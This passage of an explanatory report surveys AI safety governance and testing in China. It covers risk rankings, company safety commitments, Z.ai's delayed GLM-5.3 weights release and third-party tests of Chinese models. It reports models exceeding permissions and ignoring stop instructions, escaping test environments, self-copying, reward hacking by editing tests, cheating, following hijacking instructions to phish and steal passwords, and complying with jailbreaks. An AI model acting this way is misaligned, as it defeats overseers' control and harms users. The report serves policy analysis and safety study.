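That reassuring conclusion no longer holds. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites later tests in which models carried out multi-step attacks on their own against practice networks without active defences, and real incidents in which models left their test environments and affected outside systems. It adds that models still can't complete a whole attack against a well-defended target, which partly supports one of the 2025 findings. Results change quickly enough that cyber benchmarks need repeating with almost every new generation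 of models.

The Beijing institute's ForesightSafety Bench, one of the 2026 report's sources, tests behaviour closer to loss of control. It gives models long tasks in simulated operating systems, databases and other settings where they can use tools. Some models exceeded their permissions or did not stop when a person told them to. The national standards still lack tests of this kind. But the World Internet Conference gives no failure rates for the benchmark, and a model could fail to stop because of a badly designed control loop or because it was pursuing its task against instructions.

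Researchers at Fudan University reported in 2024 that some AI models could make working copies of themselves. Critics objected that copying files on request in a permissive test is far easier than escaping from a secured system and continuing to run elsewhere.

### Two ways of ranking the risks

Chinese institutions interpret evidence of AI risks differently. CAICT's November 2025 report gives the highest priority to dangers that are both serious and already present, and ranks risks from technologies still at the trial stage near the bottom. It gives loss of control medium-low priority. Concordia AI found it surprising that the report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed these dangers.

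The November 2026 report of the World Internet Conference takes a different approach. The CAC organises the conference, although the report states that it does not represent any institution's position. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and the contributors include people from CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Tsinghua. It assesses five groups of risk:

| Risk | Evidence | Harm |
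|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Many incidents, growing fast | Substantial |
| False information | Fakes spreading, detection unreliable | Substantial and reaching further |
| Critical systems | More high-risk uses | Increasing |
| Effects on work, education and thinking | Still emerging | Limited so far, but accumulating |
| Catastrophe and human extinction | Mainly model tests and expert judgement | Beginning to emerge, potentially severe |

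The first three are the most pressing at present, according to the report. Part of the evidence is an OECD database of incidents and hazards reported in the media, which recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. These figures partly measure journalists' interest in AI, so they are a weak guide to how fast harm is growing. They also give more weight to frequent harms, such as fraud and fake videos, than to a danger that might happen only once.

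Up to this point the report resembles CAICT's ranking, but its recommendations differ. It sorts situations by urgency and by how widespread and irreversible the harm could be, without using likelihood as a separate factor. Where both are high, it recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut the system down. It also advises caution in any work that could lead to superintelligence until people can show that such a system would be safe and controllable.

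But urgency could revive the disagreement. It depends partly on how much harm is already occurring, which would put loss of control low on the scale, and partly on how little time people would have to intervene, which could put it near the top. The report sets no numbers for either, so an official who shares CAICT's view could use the same scheme and choose long-term monitoring. The newer approach still seems better to me for a danger that people may not be able to correct afterwards, because waiting for frequent incidents could mean acting too late.

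### Does the research reach policy?

Some safety research influences policy and standards, often through people who hold two positions. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that wrote the ethical norms the science ministry published in 2021. Those norms called for AI to stay under human control at all times, and the 2026 national framework uses nearly the same words. According to AI Safety in China, TC260's safety group has a chair from Shanghai AI Laboratory and a vice-chair from CAICT, so the people who run tests also help decide which standards to write.

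Chinese researchers have also done practical work on the security of OpenClaw, an AI agent. Researchers at CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability in the software and published a patch. The Beijing institute released a security auditing tool for it, and Tsinghua and Ant Group proposed protections for each stage of an agent's lifecycle, according to AI Safety in China. Government agencies were issuing warnings about OpenClaw at the same time, but the timing alone doesn't show that they relied on this research.

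The link between safety research and government policy is better documented for chemistry. China co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In November 2025, a government white paper on arms control cited the workshop and called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". The white paper did not mention AI in its sections on biological, nuclear or cyber threats. Concordia AI suggests that the government may simply have wanted to draw attention to its own workshop.

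Influence on the top leadership is harder to trace. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA's experts may have influenced this thinking. That is plausible given the experts' connections, but the emergency guide that TC260 published five months later did not explicitly cover frontier risks.

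Foreign evidence also seems to have a lot of influence. The real incidents that the World Internet Conference cites under catastrophic risk come from OpenAI and Anthropic, not from Chinese laboratories. Chinese developers may have had fewer such incidents or published less about them.

The research has had the least effect on what a company must do before releasing a model. None of the benchmarks described here is part of the standard chatbot test. Legal scholars have also proposed stronger measures. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led the drafting of one of the model AI laws, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or use of AI that threatens human survival, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The legislature has not adopted the proposal.

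## What Chinese AI companies do about safety

No Chinese rule yet requires developers to test whether their models help with weapons or resist shutdown, so companies decide for themselves how much of this testing to do. In December 2024, 17 companies, including most of the big developers, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body under the guidance of the industry ministry. They included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu (now also called Z.ai). ByteDance signed through its cloud company, Volcano Engine. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not on the list.

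### What the 17 companies promised

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which is available in English, has six parts. Seven months earlier, 16 companies from several countries had signed a similar pledge, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI, which also signed the Chinese commitments, joined the Seoul pledge later.

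| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | A leader responsible for safety and a specialist team | Internal accountability and governance |
| Testing | Red-teaming (simulated attacks) before each release or update | Red-teaming, and risk assessment throughout a system's life |
| Limits | "Realistic safety risk baselines" | Thresholds for intolerable risk |
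| If a model exceeds a limit | Nothing specific | No development or deployment unless the company can reduce the risk enough |
| Data | Detect poisoning, encrypt data, control access | Little detail |
| Infrastructure | Penetration tests, incident response | Mainly protection of unreleased weights |
| Open-source models | "Appropriate safety measures" | No specific clause |
| Disclosure | Safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks | Similar, plus a published safety framework |
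| Research | Risks of agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements" | Risks to society |

The Seoul commitments and the Chinese text differ most in what they require when a test finds a serious danger. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. A company that signed only the Chinese text could take some measures against the danger and release the model anyway without breaking its commitment.

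In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because some of the language is identical. Singer suggests that Beijing may have found red lines too restrictive when it wanted to show that it was embracing AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had done lasting damage.

The Chinese text also contains almost nothing about political content, unlike the chatbot test that many of the same companies helped write. But it does not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or the use of models for cyberattacks either. Most of it is about ordinary security and reliability.

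Nobody has a formal duty to check whether the companies keep these promises. The companies accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text sets no deadlines or penalties. CAICT, which works closely with the AIIA, does test models. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. But in the past it has published its results without company names, so customers can't tell from them which signatory did badly. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects.

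The commitments could still influence later regulation. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA groups led by CAICT officials drew up an industry pledge. Singer writes that it laid the groundwork for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

In early February 2026, 13 companies signed a further set of AIIA commitments, on the safety of agents. They signed weeks before the OpenClaw craze peaked, so the alliance was not simply reacting to it. Some of the industry had already made promises about agent safety when the 20 organisations joined the voluntary pact on agents in November.

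### A framework that says when to stop

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, fills the main gap in the Chinese commitments by asking developers to set limits in advance and decide what they will do when a model reaches one.

For each danger, a developer considers where the model will run and what it can reach (the deployment environment), who or what could cause the harm (the threat source), and which skill would make the harm possible (the enabling capability). The developer then uses the yellow and red lines described in the previous section to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone. If the model is in the green zone, below the yellow line, the developer deploys it normally and keeps monitoring it.

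Suppose Banyan, the invented Guangzhou company, trains a coding model that turns out to be good at breaking into corporate networks. If ten engineers use it on machines with no internet connection, Banyan might reasonably place it in the green zone. The same model could be in the yellow zone as a public service, where Banyan can watch for misuse and block accounts. Publishing the weights would remove both controls, making the case for the red zone much stronger. A good framework would require Banyan to make this assessment before announcing a release date.

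Foreign developers often publish similar frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). None of the six Chinese companies discussed below is publicly known to have adopted the Shanghai framework or written its own with equivalent red lines. The lack of a framework is most awkward for Z.ai and MiniMax because they signed the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish one by the Paris summit of February 2025.

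Chinese companies have a reason to hesitate before setting red lines. A red line is useful only if the developer is willing to withhold a model that crosses it, and these companies compete largely by releasing strong models quickly and cheaply.

### What the companies publish

Alibaba has given one of the fullest accounts of its safety methods. In April 2025, it and a state standards institute published a report on large models with a chapter on safety, which AI Safety in China summarises. Alibaba trains its models on examples suited to Chinese regulations and culture. Before releasing a model, staff attack it using two in-house systems. Moyu simulates real deployments, and RedChain automatically generates attacks in several languages and media, some spread over several turns of a conversation.

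Once the service is running, software first looks for a pre-approved answer to a common question. If there isn't one, filters screen both the question and the model's answer. Alibaba also grades applications by industry, ethical sensitivity, technical features and audience, and more closely oversees those that could seriously affect public safety, privacy, social order or the economy.

Much of this would help against dangerous requests as well as political ones. But the newsletter found that the practices mostly serve compliance with Chinese rules and that the report does not discuss catastrophic risk. The library of answers and the filters are separate from the model, so people who download and run Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models themselves presumably get only the safety training. Alibaba seems aware of the problem, since the report argues that licences for open-source AI may need stricter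 limits on use.

DeepSeek said little about safety when it released its R1 model for anyone to download in January 2025. In a paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek rated the safety of the model by itself as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better when combined with an external risk control system. It also acknowledged that people could weaken the public model's protections by retraining it.

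In 2026 DeepSeek began working on reward hacking by agents, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. For example, an agent that earns points when its code passes a test might edit the test. This is one of the behaviours that TC260 now treats as a technical flaw, and an agent that learns to get around its instructions during training could do the same in a customer's system. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to work on the problem, because customers don't want to pay for code that only appears to work. So the work is welcome, but it says little about how DeepSeek would handle a danger that customers never notice.

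Moonshot has restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, Concordia AI reported at the end of October 2026. The effect depends on whether the limits are built into the model or applied only in Moonshot's own service. In the study of financial questions described earlier, Kimi's refusals disappeared when the same requests went through another company's service. If the cyber limits work the same way, an attacker could avoid them by switching provider.

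The clearest public sign of MiniMax's work on misuse is still the CAC's July remark that the company had blocked requests for malware. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many other requests succeeded. MiniMax also signed the 2024 commitments, promising to tell the public about its models' risks.

These gaps are typical of the industry, as SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results showed.

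### ByteDance's safety department

In October 2026, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, told staff in an internal email that it was setting up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. According to 許, the department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed, Wu Yonghui. Seed's existing Responsible AI team and part of its chat model team are moving into the department.

Chinese developers have mostly left safety to the staff who handle legal compliance for the whole company. The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, called Seed the first frontier laboratory in China with a separate safety department. The department's work includes rules for model behavior, safety evaluations, alignment training, protective systems and risk monitoring. It will focus on agents and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

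The department's reporting line may matter more than its name. A compliance office usually sees a model when it is nearly finished, and has little reason to ask about dangers that no regulator has mentioned. A team inside the research unit can affect training, and its head can take an objection directly to the person who decides on releases. But that person also wants the models to succeed, and neither the email nor Seed's recruitment post, as reported, gives the department a veto.

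Seed is initially hiring ten researchers, in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It has promised them computing power and other resources comparable to those of its frontier model teams, according to The News' *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Ten is few for a company of ByteDance's size, but they will join the staff who are transferring. Seed also plans to work with outside testers and universities, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. If those testers can publish their findings, outsiders will learn much more about ByteDance's models.

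### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched its model GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without releasing the weights. The company said it would delay their release for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as*.

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from further training. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the model's cyber capability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. "Emergent" is a slightly odd word, because Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company presumably expected the model to improve at these tasks, but not so quickly.

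These are Z.ai's main cyber results. The last column has the highest score by an American model in Z.ai's own comparison.

| Benchmark | What the model must do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find known security flaws | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 (Fable 5) |
| ExploitBench | Turn flaws into working attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 (Fable 5) |
| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | Complete up to 869 attack tasks | 39 | 130 | 293 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

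GLM-5.3 was therefore about as good as the American models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. It completed 15 percent of the ExploitGym tasks, compared with 34 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that Z.ai adjusted the time limit for the speed of each model it ran, so the "six hours" are not actual clock time.

Z.ai and security teams in China also tried its systems on real software and found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Some were in the Linux kernel, which runs a large share of the world's servers. My Big Plunge describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, but Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical.

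All this measured how well the model could attack. The model card has no results on how often it refuses dangerous requests, how easily people can trick it or what the extra two weeks changed. Z.ai explained its benchmark methods down to the software settings, so it could presumably have described its safeguards too.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, but people could use the model during the delay. Axios reported that selected security partners could use it in controlled environments under a tiered access programme. According to My Big Plunge, ordinary customers could already use it through Z.ai's coding products and developer interface. These reports can both be true if the partners had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers.

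Z.ai released the model's weights on 25 August according to noze, or on 28 August according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Anyone may use, change and resell them, but a business that sells access to AI models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must first pass a security review by Z.ai. This requirement could give Z.ai some control over the largest cloud companies, but it doesn't cover criminal gangs. Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, without this requirement. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, nearly five times as often as the full model.

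### What two weeks could achieve

The best argument for the delay is that it gave defenders a head start. Partners could scan their own systems before attackers had an unrestricted copy, and Z.ai could warn projects about flaws in their software. Z.ai also launched a programme to scan code on behalf of open-source maintainers.

Two weeks is a very short time to fix these flaws, though. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix one. When Z.ai announced the model, it had publicly disclosed only 53 of the 2,436 flaws its systems had found, and the other 2,383 were still secret while it notified the projects. Many were therefore probably still unfixed when the weights came out, and someone with the weights could look for the same flaws.

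A delay also gives a developer time to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but there is little sign that this worked for GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular later ran 13 attack scenarios on the released weights and the model refused none, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Z.ai may not have wanted it to refuse such work, since defenders run simulated attacks too. After a breach involving OpenAI's models, the model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards had blocked American models from helping. Even a model that refused would not have solved the problem for long because, as Z.ai acknowledged, it could not control how people modified or used the public weights.

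*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that anyone who thinks a restriction gives defenders time should name the people it affects, what they could use instead, and which protections defenders can put in place meanwhile. In the case of GLM-5.3, a state hacking unit probably had other tools and lost little by waiting for the weights. A small criminal group without access to the best American models had more to gain from the weights, but it could already try using Z.ai's public service. Withholding the weights most affected people who needed a private copy, either because the service would have blocked them or because they didn't want Z.ai to see what they were doing.

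The two-week delay was also short compared with the lag between open and closed models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was around four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Defenders can already use those months to prepare for what open models will soon be able to do, so two more weeks help only a little.

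The decision still seems right to me, and it may matter most as a precedent. Z.ai saw a dangerous capability and changed its release plans, which is the response set out in the Shanghai framework. But it named no threshold beforehand, so outsiders can't tell what result would have made it wait six months or keep the weights private. The state may eventually take over part of such decisions. Alex Colville of the Australian think tank ASPI explains that draft export controls from October 2026 would ban exports of AI with especially strong attack skills.

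### Grades from outside

The best-known grades for AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts grades each company using public documents and a voluntary company survey. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

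| Company | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- |

The three Chinese companies that received grades are near the bottom, along with Meta and xAI, so nationality can't be the whole explanation for the low grades. ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax received no grade. The grades predate GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's work on reward hacking.

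Critics object that an index like this rewards companies more for what they publish than for what they do. A company can earn credit for a well-written policy that its engineers ignore, while one that tests thoroughly but tells only the regulator may look careless. This is a particular problem in China, where companies submit their safety assessments to the CAC and the public never sees them. The institute acknowledged this problem in its summer 2025 edition, noting that self-governance and information sharing are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture and that China already has binding rules.

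The objection is partly right. But the assessments that Chinese companies file privately are mainly about the 31 content risks, so there is no reason to assume that they include unpublished tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control. Publishing tests is also useful because other people can then find mistakes in them.

Outsiders can avoid part of the problem by testing the models themselves, as Concordia AI does on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

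## What tests of Chinese models show

Chinese developers publish few safety results, so most of what outsiders know about their models comes from tests by universities, governments and other third parties. SemiAnalysis found published results for only 31 of 857 Chinese releases, and just nine releases had them by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Some of the outside tests measure how models handle political subjects that the Chinese government restricts, and others measure whether the models refuse to help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology.

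### Refusing political questions

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked one by one. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations. These are the results in Chinese:

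| Model | Year tested | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | About 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% | – |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu) | 2023 | 10% | About 8% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

Some of the inaccurate answers were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Others left out the main point. For example, an answer about internet censorship never mentioned the Great Firewall. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

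Besides regulation, gaps in training data may help explain the difference. Decades of censorship have removed a lot of material from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on what remains may know less. If that were the whole explanation, asking in English should close most of the gap. Pan and Xu found that models refused less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap also shrank on 30 milder questions, which would be hard to explain if the cause were weak technology.

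The results for ChatGLM hint that the rules increased refusals. The researchers tested a version released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the other three models. But ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain the difference, and a single model is weak evidence. Pan and Xu say their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

On a broader set of questions based on Wikipedia material, DeepSeek refused under 3 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. DeepSeek therefore stands out more for the subjects it refuses, such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, than for how often it refuses.

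### Changing only the country

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish political censorship from general caution. They gave ten models requests that were identical except for the setting: China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. They varied the setting because a cautious model might refuse to discuss any protest anywhere, which would look like political censorship if every question were about China.

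The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request when it was about China than when the same request was about another country. If they refused only because a request involved crowds, they would treat a request for help planning a peaceful march the same way whether the march was in Chengdu or Lyon. Because only the location changed, this difference is probably the best evidence that the models contain specifically political restrictions.

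Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request expressed an opinion or helped people organise, and whether it favoured or opposed the government. Organising affected refusals more than the request's stance on the government did. The models refused requests to mobilise people more often, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors left up a good deal of harsh criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective than those censors and also refused some criticism that involved no organising.

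The overall difference between Chinese and American models in this study was much less reliable. It depended on which models the researchers included, so a different sample could give quite a different overall figure for Chinese models.

### In the service or in the weights

A downloaded model keeps the restrictions it learned in training but not the filters in the company's online service.

Some refusals clearly come from the service running the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested answers about Taiwan's sovereignty. Sensitive questions sent to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned an error code, which indicates that a filter on the server intercepted them before they reached the model. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Kimi K2.6's refusals of financial questions disappeared when researchers used another company's service, so they probably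 came from the service too. No non-Chinese model in that study refused any questions.

DeepSeek's R1 also has restrictions in its weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) ran the model themselves and still got censored answers. They first used an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party, but found that an American model, o3-mini-high, also declined about 83 percent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China. The researchers therefore built a new set and removed any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They ended up with about 10,030 prompts that R1 censored.

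The prompts were selected because R1 censored them, so the results don't show how often R1 censors answers, but they do show how. Only 2.7 percent of the answers were open refusals, and the rest were stock positive statements about China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 declared that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. A study that counted only apologies and refusals would have caught about 270 of the 10,030 cases. Pan and Xu detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" in short replies, so their refusal rates may well understate censorship, though their separate check for inaccuracy catches part of the rest.

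Restrictions in the weights can also spread to other models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that smaller models DeepSeek trained on R1's output inherited some of its censorship. A newspaper in Nairobi that downloaded one of these models to summarise foreign news would avoid DeepSeek's online filter, but its summaries could still contain the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, and its editors might not notice.

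R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the two don't always match. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at 99 heavily censored topics and found that R1's reasoning nearly always contained more words related to the question than its final answer did. Reasoning text is often longer than the answer, which may account for part of this. The study's concern was that R1 kept information from users, whereas CAICT worried that it showed them too much. Ding reports that CAICT and the payments company Ant Group found that 6 percent of R1's reasoning processes touched sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk".

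Some newer models follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions much more closely in Chinese than in other languages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests AI models, asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about subjects on which the Party has a known position. The model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot seems to have tailored its restrictions to Chinese-speaking users, the audience Chinese regulators care about most, although differences in the training data could explain part of the pattern.

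American models also show signs of Chinese political influence. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found them in every model tested, using a classifier that was 91 percent accurate at telling censored Chinese text from uncensored text. Developers everywhere collect state media as part of their training text, so a model's Chinese-language answers can lean towards the official view even if its developer never wanted them to. Fortune (2026), reporting on research into this problem, says there is no evidence that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models.

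### Requests for dangerous help

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker's hidden instructions divert an agent from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

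Ten months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported more mixed results for another Chinese company. The tests included 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all with a clearly stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, with or without a jailbreak. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It was better than other open-weight models at withstanding attacks designed by an automated system, but not as good as the closed American ones.

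But GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that asked it to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI attributes this to safeguards that react to openly malicious wording, which these tasks lacked. Ten tasks is a small sample, since a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6 percent of the time (0.75^10). The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result, though. GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

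The Hugging Face case showed that defenders have legitimate uses for this kind of help, but the biology results are harder to excuse. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

In July 2026, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on software attacks and on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Attacking the whole network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American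 models.

The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, badly protected companies at most. It still means weak safeguards on Chinese models matter more than they did in 2025, when the models could do less.

In the British institute's own tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rarely refused tasks. V4-Pro occasionally did, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but the institute reports that these refusals could be overcome.

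### Chinese tests of the same dangers

Chinese testers have found similar weaknesses. Ding reports that CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models in July 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

In one part of the test, people without expertise tried to get attack code by describing what they wanted. They got working code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm unchanged, according to Concordia AI. The models refused less than 40 percent of the time against more advanced prompt attacks, and resisted 53.7 percent of the time when asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

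CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry, knew from its tests in 2025 that popular Chinese models would write attack code for amateurs. It tested no foreign models, so its figures don't show whether Chinese models were worse.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform does include foreign models. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers from around the world and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI gives these results for all the models together:

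| Test | Strong results | Weak results |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful biology questions, first benchmark | 40% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused under half |
| Harmful biology questions, second benchmark | 15% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused under 20% |
| Harmful chemistry questions | 30% of models refused over 80% | 25% refused under 40% |
| Resistance to 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% of models scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
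| Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Both biology rows measure refusals of harmful questions, but their results differ a lot. Anyone who cites a single refusal rate for biology should say which questions it comes from.

Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 on jailbreak tests, and both had low risk ratings in all four areas. For DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax, cyber, biological and chemical risk rose early and then fell. Biological risk rose steeply for Tencent's Hunyuan. The results do not divide neatly by country, since loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, made by the American company xAI.

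AI Safety in China reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the whole industry, not just in China, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The difference makes sense because a company can collect dangerous questions and train its model to refuse them, but it is harder to list every way an agent might deceive its user or ignore a limit.

The August update was more alarming, with risk indices up severalfold and several models past a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform in July, so part of the increase may come from changes in measurement. Risk can also rise while safeguards improve if the models' abilities grow faster.

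DeepSeek's latest model may show the same split. The Chinese safety company Fangcun tested version 4.1 and found large safety improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, with some results close to those of leading closed models, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. But in some cases the model put finishing its task ahead of its restrictions. Fangcun's chief executive told the state newspaper that this problem was common to large models. That may be true, but the article gives no figures to check it against.

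### How fair is the comparison with American models?

Several of these tests ran the Chinese and American models under different conditions:

| Test | Chinese models | American models | What a reader can compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, ability | Downloaded weights | Outer safeguards off | Ability |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, refusals | Downloaded weights, no added filters | Public version, filters on | Products as people can use them |
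| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Tested before the weights came out | Outer safeguards off | Ability |
| CAICT on coding models | Open-source models | None | Chinese models with each other |

The comparison of refusals is most useful, and most open to objection, in the second row. An American company can put a separate classifier in front of its model to catch questions about pathogens. CAISI counted that protection for the American models but did not use Z.ai's own online service, which might have had its own filters, so the result doesn't prove that Z.ai trained its model less carefully. But anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it without such filters, so the test was realistic for those users.

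There is little evidence comparing Chinese open models with American open models, which would be a fairer comparison. CAISI's 2025 evaluation included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss among its four American models, but the published summary gives only one refusal figure for the American models. Concordia AI found that open and closed models were about equally safe overall, but open models scored notably lower in biology. Some of the apparent gap between Chinese and American models in biology may therefore be due to the difference between open and closed models.

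Even when an open model scores well on refusal tests, the protection is also only temporary, because people with the weights can often remove the refusals. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2. American open models have the same problem, and people can often remove political restrictions in the weights too.

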